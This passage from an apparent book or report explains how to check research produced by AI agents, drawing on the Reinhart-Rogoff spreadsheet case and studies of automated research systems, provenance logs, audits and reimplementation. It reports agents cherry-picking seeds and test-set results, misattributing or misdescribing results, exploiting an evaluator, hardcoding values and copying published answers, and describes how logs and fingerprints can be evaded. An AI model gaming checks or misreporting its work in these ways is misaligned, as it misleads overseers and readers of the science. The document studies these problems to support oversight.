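| Give every year the same weight | 2.2% |

The spreadsheet range error that made the case famous accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.3 points, and the omitted years account for 1.6. These shares depend on the order in which the corrections are made. The range error, the omissions and the weighting each lower the average to 1.9% when added alone to the correct calculation. Together they lower it much further, because the omissions leave New Zealand with a single year of very poor growth and the weighting makes that year count for a seventh of the average.

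An overseer could have caught the range error by comparing the formula, which covered 15 countries, with the paper, which described 20. The weighting is harder to judge because it isn't a bug. Herndon and colleagues call it arbitrary, but they acknowledge that 19 British years may not contain 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand, because growth in one year tends to resemble growth in the next.

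Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the calculation error and rejected the other two criticisms. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they denied leaving out data selectively and said that archival research involves constant judgments. They had already used corrected New Zealand data in a 2012 paper, which put average growth at high debt at 2.3%. They also said they had always emphasised the median, which a single extreme country affects much less than the mean.

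Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, then recalculated both. Their new average was 2.0% with one historical series for New Zealand's GDP and 1.0% with another, so the choice of data for one small country changed the result by one percentage point. With the series that gave 2.0%, median growth was 2.5% for debt above the 90% line and 2.9% for debt just below it, a gap of 0.4 points compared with 1.3 in the original paper.

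In their first response, excerpted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*, Reinhart and Rogoff rightly point out that in the corrected figures, growth at the highest debt levels is still only a little more than half the rate at the lowest (2.2% against 4.2%). But the corrected figures no longer show growth collapsing when debt reaches 90% of GDP. Neither version shows that debt causes slow growth, because recessions also push debt up.

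### Four pitfalls in automated research

In the debt case, the questionable choices were visible in a spreadsheet. An automated research system makes many such choices before it writes its final code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing them.

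Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the language models couldn't have seen its answers in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers made the data themselves, they could set the difficulty and plant errors in the labels.

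To study benchmark choice, the researchers asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The datasets had meaningless names and were listed in a new random order each time, along with the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the previous scores.

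To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. They found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. The AI Scientist v2 did report 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in a fourth, but in those runs it had used a subsample of the supplied data or generated its own. Its papers didn't always disclose the change.

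The metrics test used two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and neither is a better measure of success. The planted label errors lowered one more than the other, so a system that chose metrics to make its results look better would omit the lower one. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape version first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the errors lowered it more. When they listed the colour version first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted other measures, such as F1. Luo and colleagues saw no evidence of deliberate misuse, but readers of the papers would still see results based on an arbitrary choice of metric.

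The clearest problem was selection after seeing results. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set saved for the end. Both systems have an internal scoring step that picks the most promising version of a project, and that step can see the test results. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five versions each, ranked from best to worst on all three parts of the data. They then changed only the test results, swapping them so that the best version appeared to have the worst test score and the worst version the best. If the scoring step ignored test results, its choices would stay the same.

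| Version chosen (200 trials per column) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

In an experiment that swapped test scores so that the version that did worst on validation data had the best test score, the AI Scientist v2 chose that version about half the time. This is an extreme case, because a version that does well on validation data normally does well on the test set too. The experiment shows that test results drive the choice, but it doesn't show how much this inflates the scores in a typical paper.

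### Why selection leaves no trace in the code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect the pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the problem, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which ones had it. Given only the paper from each project, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time.

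The model's accuracy at detecting selection after seeing results rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. It caught 67% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. At those rates, most flags would be wrong if the problem were uncommon. For example, if 100 of 1,000 papers had it, the model would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so about 22% of its flags would be right.

The results for leakage and metric misuse need more caution. Those problems were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The test also supplied the logs and code together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

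The logs probably matter most for detecting selection. Suppose one agent tries 20 versions of a method and submits the best, while another tries only that version and submits it. Their final programs can be identical, because the first agent made its choice outside the program, when it compared the results and deleted or ignored 19 of them. A reviewer therefore can't tell the two cases apart by reading the code or running it.

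### The best of twenty seeds

The simplest version of this needs only a random seed. Suppose that a training method scores 70% on average, and that the score varies from seed to seed in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent tries 20 seeds and keeps the best:

```python
scores = {s: train_and_test(seed=s) for s in range(20)}
best = max(scores, key=scores.get)
```

The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

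> 70 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 73.7

If the best seed is 13, the agent can delete the search and submit this:

```python
accuracy = train_and_test(seed=13)
print(f"Accuracy: {accuracy:.1f}%")
```

The program trains a real model and scores it correctly. Because the seed is fixed, it prints 73.7% on every run. With fresh seeds, its scores average 70%. If an older method also averages 70% and the agent runs it once, the new method will appear 3.7 points better on average, although the two are equally good.

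Trying more seeds raises the best score, but with diminishing returns. The best of 100 seeds would score about 75.0%, and the best of 1,000 about 76.5%. Reporting several seeds doesn't help if the agent chooses which ones. The top five of the 20 seeds would average about 72.4%, with a spread of roughly 0.9 points instead of 2, so the result would look better and more stable than it is.

The overseer can expose the problem by changing only the seed and re-running the code. One fresh seed isn't enough, because two honest runs of this method would differ by more than 2 points about half the time. The average of five fresh seeds would fall between 68.2% and 71.8% 19 times out of 20, well below the reported 73.7%. This shows that the reported number overstates the method's performance, but it doesn't prove that the agent searched for a good seed, because an agent that ran the method only once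 would score 73.7% or more by luck about 3% of the time.

Keeping the best of 20 models can also be legitimate. If the aim is to deliver one good model, the agent can choose it on the validation set, score it once on the test set, and report that as the chosen model's score. The score is misleading if the agent chooses the model on the test set or presents the score as what the method usually achieves.

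### The same data, different conclusions

An agent can vary more than the seed. In statistical work, the analyst decides which records to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty, and several choices are often defensible. In an earlier study with human researchers, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

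*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated this kind of study with AI agents, using the football data, a trial of whether AI help speeds up programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received one dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, made the other decisions itself, and submitted a report with its code. The agents ran on four language models from 2025, and each had one of five personas, which are instructions that set its attitude to the hypothesis. The most sceptical persona had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false. The most extreme one told the agent to maximise the evidence in favour, added "I DONT CARE HOW", and told it not to mention this in the report.

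The share of agents that found support for the hypothesis differed between those two personas by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and by 66 on the programming trial. Even among the survey analyses that passed an audit, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Telling the agent to search for support produced the large shifts, while telling it only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

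Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited each agent's full record and rejected 1,643 of the 4,946 runs, including 57% of those with the most extreme persona and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have been the most careful analyst, or it may have been lenient towards work in its own style.

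An overseer could re-run the code from two approved analyses that reached opposite conclusions and reproduce both numbers. Re-running the code can't show which agent was instructed to find supporting evidence.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) gives a smaller example. Two agents analyzed the same US health survey, one asked to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link. The first estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every extra 10 units of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no change (p = 0.855).

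The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per single unit. Per 10 units, its 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data) runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out that tiny effect. Much of the difference also came from the instructions, which required the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, smoking and other factors, and the second to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The example shows how easily someone can get an agent to produce a chosen conclusion, but it is weak evidence of what agents do when nobody asks for one.

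### Registered plans

Preregistration can guard against selection as well as skipped work. In the seed example, a plan to report the average of seeds 0 to 4 would give a figure close to 70%. A plan for the debt study would have settled the weighting and the treatment of the postwar years in advance, but it wouldn't have prevented the range error.

The plan has to be detailed. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, and their agents still reached opposite conclusions. In a separate check, they gave agents the full written method of one human team from the football study, and the new estimates clustered around that team's result. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single method, and the models had probably read about the football study during training. Nobody compared agents with and without a registered plan, so the check also didn't test registration itself.

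Registration is also easier to get around when analyses are quick. An agent that can finish an analysis in minutes could run 50 of them, then register a plan for the one with the most favorable result. The overseer can prevent this by withholding part of the data until the plan is registered. This may be impossible with a public dataset, because the agent can download it or may remember published findings about it.

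Ding and colleagues describe an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a training setting at once, then credits its method with the improvement. Even if the agent registered this design and followed it, the results wouldn't show which change had helped.

### Reporting every run

Another remedy is to report all the results instead of only the chosen one. A table of the results from all 20 seeds shows that 73.7% is the top of a range centred on 70%. This takes almost no extra work, because the agent has already done the runs.

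Bertran and colleagues recommend running many defensible versions of a statistical analysis and publishing the whole spread of estimates, an approach called multiverse analysis. The combinations that Herndon and colleagues calculated are a small example. Average growth at high debt was 1.9% with any one of the three main problems but 0.0% with all three, so the alarming figure depended on a particular combination of choices.

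The number of attempts also affects how to read a p-value. If an agent tests 20 worthless ideas independently at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ding and colleagues note that agents now calculate p-values automatically, but that no comparable automation checks whether a test was appropriate or corrects for the number of tests. Nobody else can make that correction without a full count of the attempts.

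An agent that keeps its own log can leave out failed runs, so the overseer should have the computing platform record every job. That record also helps catch a number attached to the wrong run. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts, which would have immediately exposed their most extreme persona, even though its reports were supposed to conceal the instruction.

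A wide collection of analyses can still mislead. Agents built on similar models may tend to make the same mistakes, so the most common answer isn't necessarily right. Whoever decides which analyses are defensible enough to include can also skew the spread of results.

### Trying to break the result

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents draw from existing data, under which a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but each extra check took time they could have spent on the next paper. Fa and Culjak argue that lack of time is no longer an excuse, because an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute one just as easily. They also want journals to require a runnable analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute its main claim.

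A very simple attack would have worked on the debt result. Dropping one country at a time shows how much the average depends on each. Without New Zealand, the published calculation gives:

> (2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.2

Removing one country out of seven turns a slight contraction into 1.2% growth. This check takes about a minute and shows that the headline result depends on a single small economy, though it doesn't reveal the range error or establish which average is right. For the seed example, the equivalent check is to run the code with new seeds.

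Fa and Culjak argue for the standard but do not test it. They point to POPPER, an existing system in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combine the results in a way that limits false positives. Its developers reported that POPPER checked hypotheses about as well as trained bioinformaticians and in much less time. It can still make mistakes, and Fa and Culjak mention a case in which an agent could mistake a significant genetic association for evidence of gene regulation.

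An agent that attacks its own work also has a reason to choose weak attacks, particularly if its training rewards positive results. The overseer can have a different agent attack the work and reward it for finding faults, though that agent may then exaggerate trivial ones.

Some claims will pass every test on the existing data and still be wrong. Fa and Culjak accept this, and say that agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. For example, dropping countries and changing weights can test whether growth was really lower in high-debt years, but not whether the debt slowed growth or the slow growth increased the debt.

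## Planted faults and evidence trails

An overseer can count an agent's discarded runs only with a log that the agent can't edit. Such a log also shows which program printed each number, so re-running the code may add little. Luo's XScientist experiment gives some evidence on this. Replaying the code exposed only two of the six kinds of planted damage, but Luo also tried three checks that don't run the code.

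### Six planted faults

XScientist saves a research project as a package containing code, results and a graph that shows which experiment led to which. Luo made 20 packages by training two simple models on ten different splits of the breast-cancer data. All 20 passed re-execution, with scores that matched to within a trillionth. Luo then planted each of the six faults in a separate copy of every package, which gave 120 damaged packages.

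The schema check tests whether each field holds the right type of data, such as a whole number for a count. The structure check also tests whether the parts of the package fit together. The integrity check compares the code and scores with fingerprints stored in the package. Replay runs the code again and compares the score.

| Planted fault | Schema | Structure | Integrity | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
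| Extra print statement in the code | – | – | Caught | – |
| Altered score | – | – | Caught | Caught |
| Experiment linked to itself | – | Caught | – | – |
| Link to an experiment that doesn't exist | – | Caught | – | – |
| Missing code | – | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong type of data in a field | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Kinds of fault caught | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Together, the checks caught all six kinds of fault, and none of them rejected an undamaged package.

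The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common one, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a one-letter change is obvious. The extra print statement changed the code's fingerprint but not the score, so the integrity check rejected the edited code and replay accepted it. That edit was harmless, but replay would also accept one that deleted a comment identifying the data as mock.

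Together, the structure and integrity checks caught all six faults, so replay caught no additional ones. That result depends on when the damage happened. Luo altered the score after XScientist had stored its fingerprint, so the score no longer matched the fingerprint. None of the planted faults tests the case where an agent saves a false score in the first place. The fingerprint would then match the false score, and replay would be the only one of the four checks that could expose it.

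An overseer doesn't need a special protocol to detect later changes. The version-control tool Git also caught all 120 damaged packages, as did a plain list of SHA-256 fingerprints. Both compared the packages with an intact copy that Luo kept separately, while XScientist's integrity check relies on fingerprints inside the package. An agent that can edit the package could update those fingerprints to match a changed score, but a separate copy would still reveal the change. XScientist gives more specific errors, such as an experiment linking to itself, but Luo didn't test whether this helps reviewers.

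Luo cautions that the packages are test fixtures, so the counts don't show what share of naturally occurring faults each check would catch. All the computations used one small dataset, and each kind of fault was the same edit made 20 times, so every result was either 20 out of 20 or zero.

### From the code to the published number

Provenance is the record that links a reported number to the run, code, data and settings that produced it. An invented example might look like this, with shortened fingerprints:

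```text
run      147
code     train.py      sha256 9f2c...
data     reviews.csv   sha256 41be...
command  python train.py --seed 3
output   line 212: test accuracy 0.8123
claim    "81.2% accuracy" -> run 147, line 212
```

The overseer's computing platform starts this record by hashing the code and data before the run. If someone later edits `train.py` or replaces the dataset, the hashes will no longer match. A hash doesn't show that the file is the dataset named in the paper, because synthetic data in a file called `reviews.csv` would also have a valid hash. For a public dataset, the overseer can compare the hash with that of the official copy.

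The platform then runs the program and logs its output. Many systems protect such a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that each entry record which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and where it came in the session. The paper lists other ways to protect the log, including digital signatures and a sandbox that monitors the agent. The proposed guarantee covers only what the system logged at the time and does not extend to what a repeat run would produce.

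A hash chain can't protect against a false entry. *Hearsay* (2026) tested this with Aider, a coding harness (the software that connects a language model to its tools). The researchers added a hash chain to Aider's record, then made Aider omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly does not promise that every event reaches the log.

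Logs can also lose information without any tampering. *Hearsay* reports that SWE-agent, another widely used harness, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The researchers noticed the gaps only because their sandbox kept a separate record outside the harness, which is another reason to have the platform write the log.

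The last step is to link each number in the paper to a line of the log. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that does this while it writes. The system tags each sentence containing a number with a line of the experiment log, and a program checks that the number matches the log. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". But the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so a reported 82% would pass if the logged result were 79%, and a gap that size could decide which of two methods looks better.

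Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, distinguish between requiring a recorded chain of evidence for every claim and requiring that the chain support the claim. A program can easily check that a tag exists and that the numbers agree, but checking that the tagged line measures what the sentence describes is harder.

### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues at Google also audited papers by ScientistOne and four other research systems. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer-systems problems, such as reducing the cost of data transfers in the cloud. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

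The audit has four checks. Score verification runs the submitted program on the original evaluator and compares the result with the paper's score, allowing a difference of 1%, or more if the evaluator's scores vary between runs. In the specification check, a language model looks for code that breaks the task's rules, for instance by hardcoding answers to known test cases. Reference verification looks up every cited work in scholarly databases. For method–code alignment, a language model compares the paper's method section with the code and fails the paper only if the algorithms are fundamentally different.

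| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | References that don't exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

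Score verification leaves out three papers per system because one problem's score includes running time, which differs between machines.

DeepScientist's results show that a score can reproduce even when the paper misdescribes the method. Eleven of the 12 scores checked reproduced, but ten of its 15 papers described a different algorithm from the one in the code. Even if those ten include the paper whose score failed to reproduce and the three whose scores were not checked, at least six of the 11 papers with reproducible scores misdescribed their method.

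Many of the re-runs failed for reasons other than invented numbers. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the submission lacked files they needed, and others gave slightly different scores because they drew random numbers without a seed. In four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the paper gave the score of a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted program scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, a version of the program with one component changed or removed. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, though in one of the four cases the paper's score was lower than the program's.

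A program that exploited the evaluator also passed the re-run. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more cheaply. DeepScientist's program shuffled values between columns and then restored the original column names. The evaluator counted rows and characters but didn't check that each value was still in the right column, so the program scored 0.697 on every run. Only two of the five language-model votes flagged the trick, so the audit didn't count it as a violation. ScientistOne used the same kind of exploit in one of its papers, and only one of the five votes flagged it, so ScientistOne's count of zero violations is too low.

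ScientistOne's other results also need some caution, because the same team built the system and designed the audit. ScientistOne checks a paper's claims against logs and code before finishing it, much as the audit later does, so it should score well. The team also had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. It found that AI Scientist v2's usual instructions suited these tasks so badly that the comparison should exclude that system's results for rule-breaking and method–code alignment. People confirmed the faults that the first three checks flagged but reviewed only a sample of the method–code judgments, and nobody measured how many faults the audit missed.

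### Real numbers from the wrong run

AI Scientist v2's 25.39 was a real result attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same fault in 47 of 53 unsupported numbers. In their study, one annotator labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, and a second independently labelled 48 of them. The two agreed on 45 of the 48, after the first had revised four labels that broke the written rules. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

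Several kinds of mix-up recurred. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or one seed's result as the average over several seeds. Others took a value from the wrong method or test condition.

The 81% may be too high. As a test, the researchers added 7 to the last decimal place of each reported number, changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, for example. About 88% of these false values still matched something in the files, so an invented number usually would too. That rate is almost the same as 47 out of 53 (89%). Some of the matches are convincing, such as the fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, because the metric was right and only the method was wrong. But one paper's figure of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum circuit matched only a log line that recorded a time of 1.57 seconds, which is weak evidence of where the figure came from.

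To separate real support from coincidence, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number with the label of each matching result. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set in the label and file name, the score is:

> |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that appear in both sets, and |C ∪ E| counts those that appear in either. In an invented example, the paper's words are "proposed", "test" and "accuracy", and the label's are "proposed", "accuracy", "mean" and "seed". Two of the five distinct words match, and the paper's set has three words, so the score is 2 ÷ (√5 × √3), or about 0.52, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12. If the label had "baseline" instead of "proposed", the score would be about 0.24 and would still pass, so the checker can miss a mix-up between methods.

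The checker also scores ten false values close to the reported one, and certifies the reported value only if it scores better than all of them. For 0.4583, the false values run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. This makes it much harder for a coincidental match to pass.

The researchers compared the checker with a simple search for the value and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same extracts as the annotators.

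| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |

The checker's approval is fairly reliable, but its failure to certify a number is only weak evidence that the number is unsupported. In the submissions that the researchers held back for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it didn't certify were properly supported. An overseer could let the checker approve what it can, use a language model to sort the rest, and have a person look at the doubtful ones. Of the 52 numbers that both the checker and the language model accepted, 51 were supported.

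The checker also revealed a weakness in the benchmark's integrity judge. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge examines only two or three numbers per paper, so Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly while many of its other numbers are hard to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they labelled too few of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm it.

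Checking large records can take a lot of storage and time. The checker failed to finish on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files exceeded a 10-gigabyte storage limit or took too long to process. Agents could prevent many mix-ups with less effort by having a program copy numbers from the results files into the paper, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend. Someone would still have to make sure that the program copies from the right run.

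### A perfect record of a hardcoded value

All these records can be accurate even if the result is fabricated. For example, the platform hashes the five-line script that adds random noise to 0.85, runs it and logs the output, "Test accuracy: 0.8528". The paper reports 85.28% and links the number to that line. The hash matches, the log is complete, the link leads to the right run, and a re-run prints 0.8528 again. The log proves that the script printed the number, but the script never tested a classifier.

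Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that their checker certifies where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound. Luo likewise notes that a matching hash doesn't show that a measurement is scientifically valid. In submission 220, a complete log would have recorded the random number generator's output just as faithfully as a real success rate.

The record still makes the fabrication easier to find. It identifies the script that produced the number, so the agent can't substitute a working classifier when someone asks to see the code. If the platform also logs which files the script opens, the overseer can see that it never read the test set. An agent could get around this by loading the test set and ignoring it, so the overseer still has to read the code.

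### How often the record exists

Most outside reviewers can't follow such a trail, because the developers haven't published it. Ding and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence in their survey of 24 automated research systems:

| Published evidence | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the system selected its results | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

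The last row includes any system that published either a seed, which helps a reviewer repeat a run, or an execution trace, which shows what happened in the original run. Fewer than nine systems may therefore have published a usable log. The researchers also didn't test whether the released code runs.

The sample is small, but the figures don't depend much on which systems it includes. Among the 22 systems from 2023 or later, nine (41%) released seeds or traces. A second person, who read only the abstracts, recoded ten of the systems and agreed with the original coding of released materials 90% of the time.

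Better record-keeping is possible. Ding and colleagues note that the Robot Scientist project, which automated yeast-genetics experiments two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. A company that runs its own agents can log every job, whether or not it publishes the logs. But logging has to start before the first run, because re-running the code later records only the new run, not the runs the agent used to write the paper.

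## Rebuilding the analysis from the written method

Reimplementation checks a reported result without using the agent's own code, which logs and re-runs both depend on. A second analyst, human or AI, writes new code from the described method, runs it on the described data and compares the outcome with the reported number. A hardcoded value or cached file in the original program can't affect the new result.

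To check submission 220 this way, the analyst would have to actually run the grid experiment and could not rely on the 0.85 hardcoded in the original script. Thomas Herndon also attempted a reimplementation when he first tried to reproduce the debt figures from public data.

This kind of check takes a lot of skilled work. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) note that recent efforts to check social-science papers needed hundreds of trained researchers and still covered a negligible fraction of the literature. They tested whether AI agents could rebuild analyses from the written methods.

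### Forty-eight papers without their code

The test used 48 papers in economics and political science. An outside institute had already confirmed that each paper's own code reproduces its results, so broken code can't explain a mismatch between the rebuilt and published results. The study therefore measures how often a rebuild reproduces apparently sound results, but doesn't test whether a rebuild detects fabrication.

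The system first has a language model read the whole paper and write out the method, including the data sources, the filters, the construction of each variable and the exact regression behind each table. The model is told to leave out all estimates and any hint of an effect's size or direction. Another model copies the paper's tables into a structured form, and the system blanks out the values. A hypothetical row that read "Years of schooling, 0.082 (0.011)" would keep its label and lose both numbers.

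The reproducing agent then receives the written method, the blank tables and the least processed version of the data. It writes a Python script for each table and fills in the blanks. None of the papers' main code was in Python, so an agent that remembered some of it would still have had to translate it.

Finally, a program compares each number with the original and grades it. An A means a difference of less than 2%, a B less than 20%, a C less than 40% and a D less than 60%. Anything further off, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. Numbers close to zero have separate limits, because a tiny difference there can be a large percentage.

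### Why the agent must not see the answer

In early versions of the system, the agents could see the published results, and Kohler and colleagues found that they often copied them directly. An agent can also use the answer in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose that the published figure is 0.42 and the agent's first attempt gives 0.31. The written method leaves five choices open, such as whether to drop people with missing incomes, and each has two reasonable options. That makes 32 versions of the analysis. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing close enough to 0.42, the chance that at least one would is:

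> 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

Real versions resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower. But an agent that knows the published number can keep trying versions until one matches, and the final script will look like an honest reimplementation. This is the same selection as keeping the best of 20 seeds, except that the target is the published number instead of the highest score.

Kohler and colleagues blocked web searches and told the agents to stay inside their own workspace. The original papers and code were on the same machine, outside that workspace, so the researchers also audited the runs. A program listed every file path and web address in each agent's log, and a language model looked for signs of forbidden access. The researchers inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any with a leak.

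A separate audit checked the agents' own scripts for hardcoded results. Of 336 runs, 37 did not get a clean rating. Those runs averaged 2.50, against 3.02 for the clean ones, on a scale where an A is worth 5, so there is no sign that hardcoding inflated the scores. The agents may have hardcoded results mainly on papers they were already failing to reproduce. Even so, an overseer who uses agents to check other agents has to audit the checkers too.

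Even an isolated model may have learned the published findings in training. To test whether this affected performance, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it. Two agents did about equally well on both groups, but ten papers are too few to rule out an effect.

### How much came back

Kohler and colleagues tried seven combinations of a language model and a harness. Their main measure was regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes with a given factor. The agents didn't fill in every blank:

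| Harness and model | Coefficients produced | All numbers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 85% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 84% | 67% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 84% | 54% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 81% | 64% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 80% | 57% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 76% | 52% |

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, with 91% of the coefficients it produced having the same sign as the original. The same model in mini-SWE-agent was the least accurate, at 78%, so the harness made a large difference. The two Codex combinations and Claude Code fell between them. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. If missing coefficients count as failures, the best agent got the sign right for about 74% of all coefficients (91% of the 81% it produced).

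The best agent also put more than 80% of its coefficients inside the original's 95% confidence interval. That standard is lenient because both analyses use the same sample, so sampling error can't explain a gap between them. If the original coefficient is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which includes a rebuilt value of 0.03 even though it is 70% too small. On the stricter letter grades, the best agents reproduced just over a fifth of the tables at grade A and more than 60% at grade A or B.

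OpenCode with GPT-5.4, the most accurate combination, took more than twice as many actions as the others, ran longer and cost more. Kohler and colleagues think this extra effort explains at least part of its lead.

The same agent also got different numbers when it repeated the work. Two of the agents attempted 20 papers three times each. The grades for more than 80% of the tables stayed within one step of each other, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between attempts. If an overseer orders only one reimplementation and it doesn't match the paper, the mismatch may be due to an unlucky attempt.

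Machine-learning experiments may be harder to rebuild than social-science tables because they often involve long training runs with random variation. Most of ABE-Ralph's attempts had at least one problem.

### Gaps in the paper and mistakes by the agent

Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the original code with the rebuilt code and look for the cause of each serious mismatch. It found a specific cause for more than three-quarters of them. The most common cause was a paper's description that left out a step or contradicted the authors' own code. Mistakes by the reproducing agent came second, and were much less common among the strongest agents. Other causes included missing data and errors in the system's summary of the method.

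One paper didn't explain that its dataset coded Democrats as 200. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a C for the table, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200 and got a B. Because of guesses like this, the better agents had fewer mismatches blamed on the papers. Some of their successful matches therefore depended on assumptions that the papers didn't support.

Many of the largest discrepancies had a trivial cause. For example, a paper might report dollars while the dataset uses cents, which makes the rebuilt number 100 times the reported one. An overseer should rule out a difference in units before treating a huge gap as a sign of fabrication.

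### Credit for the method as well as the number

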